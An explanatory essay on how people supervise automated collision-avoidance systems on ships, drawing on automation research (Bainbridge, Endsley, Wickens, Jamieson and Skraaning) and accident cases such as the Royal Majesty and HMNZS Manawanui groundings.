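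A mode that the crew doesn't notice can be enough to cause a disaster. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Endsley suggests in slides on automation that the crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but, because the automation was in a different mode, entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses only about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending about four times as fast as intended.

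Collision-avoidance software has its own modes. For example, it may hold course because it treats the supervised ship as the stand-on ship, a role that does not exist in fog. A supervisor who doesn't know which rules the software is applying can't tell whether it is right to hold course.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge called this camouflage and advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific (they date it to 1989, but it happened in 1985). One engine was gradually failing, but the crew did not realise how serious the problem was because the autopilot kept correcting for it. When the autopilot could no longer cope, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A ship's track-keeping system could similarly apply more and more rudder to counter a steering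 fault while the ship stays on its track.

She also had a more fundamental objection to supervision. Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Nobody can check them in real time, so the supervisor can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the designers didn't trust human judgement to make the decision, it's odd to rely on human judgement to approve it.

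This argument is strong for a chemical process with hundreds of interacting variables, but weaker for ships. A navigator can check a proposed turn without following the software's reasoning, because the resulting passing distance is easy to calculate and there are usually a few minutes to do it. But if the operator's screen and the software use the same faulty radar track, the calculation will be correct and the ship could still be in danger. The operator therefore needs some information that does not pass through the software, such as a camera picture or the raw radar image.

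Bainbridge was writing about systems that followed rules written by engineers. In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that Bainbridge's warnings still hold and that AI adds new problems. More capable and adaptive systems are harder for people to understand, and their limits and biases are harder to see. When these systems communicate naturally and fluently, it is also harder to judge how far to trust them.

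Supervisors notice failures late partly for technical reasons. If software classifies encounters by fixed rules, an investigator can trace why it mistook a head-on meeting for a crossing. A neural network that recognises ships in camera images has no written rule that specifies which vessels it will miss. Its developers can test it on many images, but they might learn only from a near miss that it fails to recognise small wooden boats against a low sun. Retraining may fix that fault and introduce another. A supervisor who has spent six months learning when to distrust the software may then have to start again after an update, perhaps without knowing that they need to.

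### The automation conundrum

One might expect better software to solve the problem by failing less often. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, argues that improvement has a cost, which she calls the automation conundrum. As designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over when they have to. (A robust system is one that handles a wide range of conditions.)

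In Endsley's human-autonomy system oversight model, situation awareness depends on where operators direct their attention and how engaged they are in the task. When software is reliable, operators come to trust it and turn to other work. They also become less engaged when the software makes more of the decisions. Designers can counter these effects by showing operators more about the system, leaving them part of the task, or adjusting how much the software does as conditions change. The model gives the direction of each factor's effect but not its size, so it can't predict how much attention will fall for a given gain in reliability.

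Figures from self-driving cars suggest how quickly people lose chances to practise taking over as automation improves. Endsley's 2018 presentation tabulates how far test cars in California drove between disengagements, when the automated driving stopped and a person took over. For Google's cars (later Waymo's), the distance rose from 1,244 miles in 2015 to 5,596 in 2017. At those rates, someone driving 12,000 miles a year would have gone from about ten takeovers a year to about two.

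A simple calculation shows how rarer failures can be missed more often and still do less harm. All the numbers here are illustrative. Call the software's failures per 1,000 encounters f, and the share of them that the supervisor misses m. The number of missed failures per 1,000 encounters is then

f × m.

| Software | Failures per 1,000 encounters | Share missed | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
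| Original version | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Slightly better version | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Much better version | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

With ten encounters in a watch, a supervisor of the original version would face a failure about once every ten watches. A supervisor of the much better version would face one about once every hundred watches and would be three times as likely to miss it. Because failures would be ten times rarer, the number missed would still fall by 70%.

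The slightly better version leads to more missed failures, because it fails half as often but the supervisor misses two and a half times as large a share of its failures. In general, the number of missed failures falls when the failure rate shrinks by a larger factor than the share missed grows. A supervisor who misses 20% now can get at most five times worse, since nobody can miss more than 100%. Cutting the failure rate by more than a factor of five will therefore reduce missed failures, however inattentive the supervisor becomes.

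That guarantee covers the number of missed failures per encounter, not the damage they do. If the remaining failures are unusual ones that leave little time to respond, each may be more likely to end in a collision. Owners may also use the better software to justify sending ships into busier waters or assigning more ships to each operator, so the software would handle many more encounters.

The conundrum is a reason not to assume that supervisors will catch the same share of failures in every system. If people catch 80% of failures in a simulator where failures are common, a designer who assumes the same rate for a system that fails once a year will make a far too optimistic safety calculation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded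 that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved three and a half decades later, despite the research her article had inspired.

concluded that the problems she described remained unresolved three and a half decades later, despite all the research her article had inspired.

### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that terms like "complacency" explain failures at all. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called such concepts folk models, everyday ideas that pass for scientific ones. They argued that these concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem down into measurable parts. They also argued that nobody can prove the concepts wrong and that people stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for.

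The charge is that the explanation is circular. The operator is said to have missed the lost echo because they had lost situation awareness, and we infer that they had lost it because they missed the echo. "Complacency" is circular in the same way and adds a hint of blame. Dekker describes how, after an accident, engineers and regulators may insist that a system was safe and gave all the right information, if only people had looked at it.

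Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that all three are distinct from performance, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and that claims about them can be tested and found false.

The reply succeeds for situation awareness in experiments, where the term is more than a new name for slow decisions. Researchers can pause a task and test what people know before a failure, so they could find that someone with poor awareness coped well or that someone with good awareness coped badly. Endsley and Kiris found a link between awareness and decision time, but their experiment could have shown none. They also found that people's understanding suffered while their knowledge of the facts did not, which decision times alone could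 not have shown.

The evidence that complacency explains missed failures is weaker. Gawron describes an experiment by Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire on their potential for complacency and then watched an automated system for failures. Those with high scores monitored worse. This finding isn't circular, since the scores came from a separate questionnaire. But the high scorers also did worse at a tracking task they did by hand, where there was no automation to be complacent about. Complacency scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts. The complacency questionnaire may mainly have identified easily distracted people.

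Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki proposed a stricter test in *Attention and complacency* (2000). To call an operator complacent, one has to show that they checked a display less often than a sensible strategy would require. A missed failure is not enough evidence, because someone with several things to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time. An operator who checks six ships in turn will miss some events even when doing the job well.

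Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is strongest in accident investigation. Nobody asked the crew what they knew just before the accident, so an investigator usually has to infer their awareness from their actions, which makes the explanation circular again. The labels also do little to settle what went wrong in the Strasbourg crash. Gawron cites an article that uses it as an example of complacency, while Endsley suggests in her slides that the crew confused two descent modes. An airline that accepts the first account might tell its pilots to be more careful, whereas the second suggests a problem with the display.

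*Broken components versus broken systems*, a commentary on a later article by Dekker, keeps the concept of situation awareness but argues that systems lose it, not people. On this view, when the software drops an echo, the display doesn't show it and the operator doesn't notice, all three share the failure. This discourages blaming the operator, but an investigator still has to find out which piece of information went missing, when, and whether anyone ashore could have seen that it was gone.

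## How the two problems have shown themselves in ship accidents

Sarter and Schroeder could show that wrong advice was worse than none because nine of their pilots flew without an aid. An accident investigator can't observe how a crew would have acted without the screen, and so has to look for signs of the two problems in logs, recordings and testimony.

The best sign of decision bias is that the officer had contrary evidence before deciding but dismissed it because of what a display showed. For example, the officer may have acknowledged a lookout's warning and then done nothing, or may cite the display as the reason for not acting.

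An operator who was out of the loop usually didn't notice the contrary evidence. The operator missed a change of mode, carried on for a long time without noticing that anything was wrong, or spent the first minutes of the emergency working out where the ship was and what was steering it.

Other accidents have little to do with either problem. An exhausted or untrained officer, or one dazzled by the sun, could make the same mistake on a ship with no automation.

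### A cruise ship 17 miles off its track

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was 17 miles away, in a shipping lane. Nobody died, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to a loose cable.

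The cable between the GPS receiver and its antenna ran across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and it came apart about 52 minutes after the ship left the pier. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This estimate did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while the real ship drifted 17 miles in about 33.5 hours, an average of half a knot.

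### What the equipment hid

The officers' main console displayed the estimated positions the same way it had displayed the satellite positions. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that other equipment would check for the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank data.

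The autopilot also sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead-reckoning estimate. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, with the same heading and speed, the two estimates agreed however far the ship drifted.

A comparison with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on board, would have exposed the error. Near Bermuda the two systems normally agreed to within a mile, so an alarm might have needed a limit of a mile and a half. Drifting at half a knot, the ship would have reached that limit in three hours, about 30 hours before it ran aground.

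The receiver's own warning was weak, consisting of a one-second chirp and the letters SOL and DR in small type. The receiver was in the chart room behind the console, and the installer had not connected an external alarm.

Every hour, the officers plotted the ship's position using coordinates copied from the same small screen that showed the letters. If they did this for the whole passage, they looked at the screen more than 30 times. All of them knew what the letters meant, but said they had not seen them. This is the clearest sign that they were out of the loop, and it bears out Bainbridge's warning that people can copy down readings without taking them in. The plotting was also useless as a check, because it only transferred the receiver's error to the paper chart.

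The NTSB suggests that the officers also missed the letters because of their experience on earlier voyages. The GPS signal had often dropped out for a few minutes, and the loud alarm had usually sounded as well, so the officers had probably learned to wait for the alarm and pay little attention to the letters.

### What the officers saw and discounted

During the last four hours there were several signs that did not depend on the GPS.

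| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar echo appeared where the officers expected the first buoy of the shipping lane. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. | The chief officer couldn't see it in the glare, but told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. |
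| By 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared. | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it. |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing. |

The second officer later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. This is strong evidence of decision bias, because he knew that the buoy was missing and gave the automated position as his reason for dismissing this contrary evidence.

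The case against the chief officer is weaker because he had much less reason for doubt than the second officer did later. The echo appeared at about the time, bearing and distance he expected, so it seemed to agree with the map. He should still have confirmed which buoy it was.

At about 22:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He checked the position in the chart room and ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The crew spent most of those last five minutes finding out where the ship was, which is typical when people recover from being out of the loop.

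The grounding also had more ordinary causes. The depth alarm was still set to zero, its harbour setting. At the usual 3 metres, it might have warned the officers up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The officers had learned the bridge system on the job, and the owner had not bought the manufacturer's training. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, partly because the second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two hours before this one.

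The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) wrote in its 2025 annual report that crews are often "reluctant to use system alert functions", according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025).

### A survey ship with its autopilot on

On the evening of 5 October 2024, HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship with 75 people on board, ran aground while surveying the seabed near a reef in Samoa. It sank the next day. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructs the events from the ship's voyage data recorder, which recorded voices on the bridge and the movements of the thrusters, the swivelling propellers that drove and steered the ship.

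- **18:11:13:** The ship turned under manual control to a heading of 340°, towards the reef.
- **18:13:08:** The thrusters began to move in the way they did under autopilot.
- **18:14:47:** The officer of the watch used the thruster controls to turn to starboard, but the ship held its heading.
- **18:15:57:** The officer told the supervisor on the bridge that there was no steering to starboard.
- **18:16:43:** The officer ordered the thrusters astern, but they continued to push the ship ahead.
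- **18:17:20:** The captain reached the bridge and heard that the ship would not stop.
- **18:17:59:** The ship hit the reef at about 10.7 knots.
- **18:27:40:** The crew switched off the autopilot and regained full control of the thrusters.

The officers believed that the thrusters had failed, but the court found no evidence of a steering or control failure. The autopilot was still on, so the thrusters did not follow the officers' steering orders, but they did respond to orders for more power. The crew raised the power from 40% to 100% to turn and stop the ship, and this drove it towards the reef faster. At 18:15 the ship was about half a mile from the reef and making about 6 knots. At a steady speed the crew would have had five minutes, but because the ship was speeding up they had about three.

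The crew could have regained control even with the wrong diagnosis. They believed a thruster had failed, and the first step on the bridge's emergency card for that fault was to switch from autopilot to manual control. When the officer reported the loss of steering, two minutes remained, which might well have been enough to save the ship.

The captain reached the bridge only 39 seconds before the impact and was told that the engines were going full astern. For the next nine minutes the crew tried backup controls, bow thrusters and anchors before someone asked about taking the ship out of autopilot. Someone who joins an emergency can easily take on the first person's mistake, and an operator ashore who takes over from a colleague would face the same risk.

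No automated aid recommended the heading or suggested that the thrusters had failed, so the accident shows no sign of automation-induced decision bias. The crew did not even comment when the electronic chart sounded an alarm. They were out of the loop in that they had lost track of what was steering the ship. Hours of passive watching did not cause this, because the autopilot had been on for only 99 seconds when the first turn failed. The ship had switched between manual control and autopilot several times in the previous half hour, which made it easy to forget which one was on.

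Inadequate training probably explains more of this accident than boredom does. The supervisor had not completed all the thruster courses, and neither the supervisor nor the captain held the required endorsement for this ship. The officer of the watch held the endorsement, but the court found that the officer had not completed the qualifying courses. The ship also had no navigation plan for the survey in its electronic chart, and the court found no evidence that the navy had approved the ship for survey work.

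The New Zealand Defence Force court identified 12 contributing factors, including haste, poor supervision and weak risk management. It found that fatigue had not contributed to the grounding, although some of the engineers were exhausted. It chose not to look for a single root cause because it could have focused on one or two causes and missed how the others interacted. The terms "decision bias" and "out of the loop" call for the same caution, because each can describe part of an accident without explaining all of it.

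### Collisions with uncrewed vessels

The closest recent case involving an uncrewed vessel happened on 19 September 2025, when *Iceni Legend*, a 22-metre vessel carrying workers to a wind turbine off the English coast, collided with X18, an uncrewed survey vessel less than 5 metres long. X18 sank. MAIB has not yet published its full report. Its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives the basic facts but no causes. The investigators have considered the conditions that day and whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other.

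CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from a confidential reporting programme, describes what may be the same accident. The crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew reportedly did not see the low uncrewed vessel. This suggests the causes were glare and a small target rather than decision bias or an out-of-the-loop problem. To judge the remote operator, an investigator would also need to know what was on the operator's screen, when the crewed vessel appeared there and whether there was time to avoid it.

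The NTSB has completed its investigation of an earlier collision, in which a motor yacht ran over a 16-foot uncrewed vessel on Lake Erie in August 2024. The uncrewed vessel was collecting water samples for a US government agency. Investigators found that it was hard to detect and not properly monitored (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The collision caused $186,000 in damage to the uncrewed vessel and $100,000 to the yacht (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*).

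The phrase "not properly monitored" could describe an operator who was watching but had lost track of the traffic, or one who was busy with something else and not watching. A better display might help the first operator, but the second needs fewer other duties or a colleague to keep watch.

Staffing can matter on crewed ships too. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the English coast at about 16 knots, and one person died. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, according to the MAIB findings in gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*. A lookout can supply evidence that an officer would otherwise miss, but this doesn't help if the officer discounts it, as happened on *Royal Majesty* when two lookouts reported the lights and the white water.

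### Judging decisions without hindsight

The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* received the signs that the GPS was wrong one at a time, while using a bridge system that had been reliable for years. Every red light looks like an obvious warning to people who read about the accident because they already know about the GPS error.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could have looked to him. Suppose that he began his watch thinking the odds of a large GPS error were 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that high red lights are 100 times as likely to appear if the ship is off track as if it is on track. For a missing buoy the ratio is 20, and for white water ahead it is 50. If the signs are independent, he can multiply the odds by each ratio in turn:

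- after the red lights, 1 to 100
- after the missing buoy, 1 to 5
- after the white water, 10 to 1

On these numbers, he could reasonably have believed the GPS until the last quarter of an hour, but he should have checked it much sooner. By 21:45 the odds of a serious error were 1 to 5 and there were 40 minutes left. To check, he only had to change the radar's range from 6 to 12 miles or read the position from the Loran-C. Odds of only 1 to 100 would have justified that small effort on a ship carrying 1,509 people. An investigator can therefore fairly criticise him for failing to check without assuming that he should have known the GPS was wrong.

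Testimony after an accident can also be unreliable. *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer said that he had compared the two navigation systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. By then the ship had probably drifted about 14 miles, and the Loran-C gave the correct position at the grounding site. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the systems. The voice recording from *Manawanui* is much better evidence of what people believed at the time, although it omits anything they noticed but didn't mention.

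Investigators may also find what their theories lead them to expect. The NTSB report describes *Royal Majesty*'s officers as both "out of the control loop" and biased towards the map display. It cites Endsley and Kiris as well as Mosier and Skitka, and Endsley gave the agency a presentation on situation awareness during the investigation. The report illustrates both problems well but is not independent evidence for the theories behind them.

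### The accidents that did not happen

Accident reports can show how supervision fails but not how often, because investigators see only the software failures that a supervisor missed and that ended in serious harm. They rarely see the failures that a supervisor caught or the human mistakes that the software prevented.

*Royal Majesty*'s earlier GPS failures are an exception. During those failures the alarm sounded, the officers changed the autopilot's mode, and the signal returned, usually within minutes. Investigators heard about these successes only because the ship later ran aground.

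The same gap makes accident percentages hard to interpret. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. This is a good argument for training, but it does not show whether the equipment causes more accidents than it prevents. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar voyages with and without the equipment, including those on which nothing went wrong.

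Voluntary reports supply a little of what is missing. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes how sailing vessels entering a harbour surrounded an uncrewed vessel and its support boat, leaving neither with room to manoeuvre safely. But people choose which near misses to report, and they can't report those they never noticed. Remote centres could keep better records by logging every takeover and software fault, including those that caused no harm. They would still need to replay some uneventful voyages to find faults neither the software nor the operator detected.

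## Deciding which tasks the ship does and which stay with people

Before designing displays or deciding how many operators a remote centre needs, someone has to choose how much of collision avoidance the software will do. It could inform the officer about the traffic, recommend a turn, turn unless the officer vetoes it, or turn without giving the officer a veto. This choice changes the officer's job and the mistakes the officer can make.

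### Four ways to handle the same turn

Suppose that the software has again missed the small fishing boat to starboard as the red ship approaches from ahead.

Software that only informs shows the closest point of approach and identifies the meeting as head-on. The officer has to work out a turn, which means looking at the water the ship would turn into, where the boat is. Wrong information can still bias the decision, for instance if the software mistakes a head-on meeting for a crossing, but the officer has to think before acting on that mistake. However, a tired or busy officer gets little help from this kind of software.

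Software that recommends "12 degrees to starboard" encourages decision bias, because the officer can accept the turn without working one out. The officer still has to give the order, and so has some reason to keep following the traffic.

A veto makes decision bias and out-of-the-loop problems more likely, because the officer has to disagree with the software before a deadline, possibly after losing track of the traffic. In the ship experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, students had eight seconds to stop the aid's action and went along with more than half of its wrong recommendations.

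If the software acts alone, there is no human decision to bias, but anyone who is supposed to step in when it fails will probably be out of the loop.

| The software | If the officer does nothing | Main problem it invites |
|---|---|---|
| informs | the ship holds its course | late or poor decisions by the officer, with some bias |
| recommends | the ship holds its course | decision bias |
| acts unless vetoed | the ship turns | decision bias and being out of the loop |
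| acts alone | the ship turns | being out of the loop |

The middle column matters more than it might seem. Suppose 1,000 encounters call for a turn, the software picks a wrong one in 10 of them, and the officer fails to respond 5% of the time. If the software only recommends turns, the officer fails to respond in about 50 encounters, and in nearly all of them the ship carries straight on when it should have turned. If the software turns the ship unless the officer vetoes it, a wrong turn goes ahead about once in 2,000 encounters. Even if the veto made the officer so passive that they failed to respond half the time, only five wrong turns would go ahead in 1,000 encounters.

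These invented numbers make recommendations look slightly worse than they are, since the software could sound an alarm when nobody answers. They also leave out officers who answer and accept a wrong turn. Still, they show why a sensible designer might choose a veto despite its problems.

### Ten levels of automation in a target game

Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested finer divisions of the work in the game where 30 students had to eliminate moving targets. There were always too many targets to eliminate before they reached the centre of the screen, so the students had to choose which ones to eliminate.

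Kaber and Endsley split the task into four functions: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by giving each function to the student, the computer or both. Under "batch processing", for example, students queued targets and the computer eliminated them, while under "full automation" the computer did everything.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to play by hand for one minute. The other two trials tested situation awareness.

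Endsley and Kaber reported what appears to be the same experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). While the automation worked, students benefited most from having the computer carry out their choices. But students who had no part in carrying them out recovered worse when the automation failed.

Performance was worse when the student and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suspected that sharing the job gave the students too much to do. A bridge display that lets the officer add turns to the software's list could also give the officer too much to do in heavy traffic.

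According to Kaber and Endsley, students recovered worst from failures after two levels of automation at which they queued targets in advance, worse even than after full automation, where they had done nothing. They were apparently thinking about future targets and paid too little attention to the failure in front of them. An operator ashore who is approving the next hour's route when the software loses an echo could make the same mistake.

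It was also surprising that students understood the state of the game better when the computer did the selecting, because Endsley and Kiris had found that automating decisions reduced situation awareness. Kaber and Endsley suggest that having less to do gave the students time to take in the screen. This is plausible for a game with too many targets, but it may not apply to a quiet night watch, where the operator already has plenty of time.

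The experiment was small for ten levels, with only six failure trials per level if the researchers spread the trials evenly. Implementation is also different at sea. Clicking on targets took up much of the students' time, but a navigator can order a turn in seconds, and autopilots have carried out such orders for decades. It might still be worth having operators enter the new heading themselves, since this would take little time and keep them involved in the part of the task that helped the students recover.

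### Where choosing begins

Small experiments often give conflicting results, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the findings. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse. They also had lower situation awareness. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

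The experiments used very different tasks, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation between automation and performance. A correlation of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, −1 means it worsened with every step, and 0 means there was no pattern. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking the task back after a breakdown. These figures measure how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much.

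The trade-off was steepest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. In these experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. On a ship, this boundary lies between telling the officer that a meeting is head-on and recommending a turn of 12 degrees to starboard.

The −0.90 is less solid than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown. Sarter and Schroeder's icing study was one of the other four. The analysts counted how its pilots did with an accurate aid but left out the stalls that followed wrong advice, because the −0.90 covers only complete breakdowns. The icing study therefore separately supports the same boundary, since wrong advice did more harm when the display gave a command than when it described the ice.

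The meta-analysis found no level of automation that offered the benefits without the risk. It recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover would have serious consequences. For collision avoidance, this favours software that gives operators information to help them choose and carry out manoeuvres.

### Nuclear crews who did not lose track

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of those 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that these four show little sign of the expected pattern. They argue that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours may not apply to complex work.

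The four experiments are also weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, because only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people performed when they had to take the task back.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction under harder conditions, with licensed crews following realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system helped the crews test the pressure-relief valves, and the researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. During the valve test, one valve stuck open and the crew had to deal with it.

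Crews with more automation did not handle the stuck valve measurably worse, and their situation awareness was better. The expected drop in workload did not appear.

Two earlier studies had similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in to deal with faults. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew was out of the loop and narrowed them down to 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

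In the other study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures. The study was probably tiny, because the reported statistics imply only six participants if each person worked at all three levels. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

Jamieson and Skraaning also criticize levels of automation more broadly. For a 1998 study, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done, they could get almost any order, depending on how they calculated it. They also cite a US aviation report on airlines that had trained pilots with a fixed hierarchy of levels. Several airlines dropped the hierarchy because pilots switch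 parts of an autopilot on and off in combinations that do not fit one.

A ship's automation is also hard to describe with a single level. A supervisor might have track-keeping on, speed control off and collision avoidance set to recommend. The next officer on watch would learn very little about this arrangement from "level three", so a designer should specify who does what for each function.

### The replies, and what divides the two sides

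Wickens and colleagues welcomed the realism of the 2020 study but argued that it did not test the lumberjack effect. They had five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system kept working.
- The researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance during a failure.
- Their measure of awareness asked operators which readings were important, which is different from knowing what the readings were at the time.
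- With eight crews, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

Researchers disagreed partly about whether levels of automation are worth keeping. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, wanted detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that researchers could simplify or extend the trade-off model to make it more useful. Endsley replied in 2018 that the level of automation remains a key part of design. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats the level as one of several choices, along with which function to automate and when.

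The dispute over the nuclear crews resumed in 2024. Endsley agreed with most of Wickens's objections but thought the stuck valve was a fair example of a failure. She added that every scenario contained the same kind of fault, so the crews could have come to expect it. She also argued that they had no other task to distract them, and pointed to the many aviation accidents in which experienced pilots had lost track of what their automation was doing.

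Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews did have other problems to deal with at the same time, and that some crews never found the trick of isolating the stuck valve. They had already addressed the objection about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They were wary of the operators' complaints, which might reflect unfamiliarity with a new system.

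For ships, the first objection is the most important. A stuck valve resembles a steering fault that occurs while the collision-avoidance software is working normally. The nuclear results suggest that automating a crew's routine steps need not make them worse at handling that kind of fault. The results provide much less evidence about a lost echo, where the software itself fails and nobody hears an alarm. The nuclear crews also worked in teams, while an officer on a night watch may be alone.

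The accidents don't settle the question either. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers were experienced and still lost track of their ship's position, so expertise doesn't always prevent this. But accident reports can't show how the risk changes as automation increases, which is what the lumberjack effect concerns.

Research on navigators has not filled the gap. Aylward (2022), in *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support*, studied 65 bridge officers and 16 operators of vessel traffic services, the shore stations that monitor and advise ships. Most worked in bridge simulators, and one of the study's three projects tested a collision-avoidance aid. The officers expected decision support to change their work, though not always as its designers intended. Aylward relied mainly on interviews, observation and other qualitative methods, which are good for finding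 such mismatches but can't show which of the four options leads to the fewest collisions.

A study that could settle the dispute would assign qualified navigators in a full bridge simulator to one of the four options, or to a fifth group that navigates without the software. All of them would have other work to do. Each would face only one failure, after hours of normal operation, because people who have seen one failure start looking for the next. The failure would be a wrong turn, an echo lost without warning or a steering fault. The researchers would measure passing distance and response time, and freeze the simulation for some participants to find out what they knew.

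Such a study would need about 195 navigators to test five groups on one type of failure, three times as many as Aylward recruited across several projects. This estimate assumes that the share of people who miss the failure rises from 20% under one option to 50% under another. Researchers would need about 39 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Until someone runs the study, a designer can reasonably treat the boundary between informing and recommending as a warning, while expecting trained crews to do better than students.

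### Taking people out of a task

Supervisors can't usefully contribute to some tasks. If the software needs to act within seconds, or the supervisor has no independent way to check it, asking for approval adds delay and gives the company someone to blame. It may be better to let the software do these tasks alone.

Cars already divide control between the driver and the machine. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) distinguishes sharing a task, where the driver and the car steer at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. Automatic emergency braking is a form of trading in which the car takes control without the driver's approval and can override the driver. The three researchers debated the two approaches and agreed that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones.

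Emergency braking usually makes a car safer when it is about to hit something, but a ship has no equivalent. A large ship takes a long time to stop, and a sudden turn away from one vessel may put it in front of another. Software that acts alone in a close encounter therefore has to assess the whole traffic situation correctly.

A simple comparison shows when removing the supervisor would reduce errors. Let f be the share of encounters that the software gets wrong and m the share of those errors that the supervisor misses. Supervisors can also do harm by overriding a correct manoeuvre, so let c be the share of correctly handled encounters that they spoil. With a supervisor, the share of encounters that go wrong is

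f × m + (1 − f) × c.

Without one it is simply f. Removing the supervisor is better when

f < c / (1 − m + c).

Suppose supervisors spoil one correct manoeuvre in 10,000. If they miss 60% of the software's errors, removing the supervisors helps only if the software fails in fewer than about 2.5 encounters per 10,000. If they have so little time that they miss 98%, the threshold rises to about 50 per 10,000.

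That second threshold is easy to meet only because the supervision is nearly useless. Software that gets one encounter in 200 wrong would be dangerous with or without a supervisor, and the right response would be to improve the software or keep the ship out of such encounters. An owner who wants to remove the supervisor should also have to show that the software does at least as well as a competent navigator.

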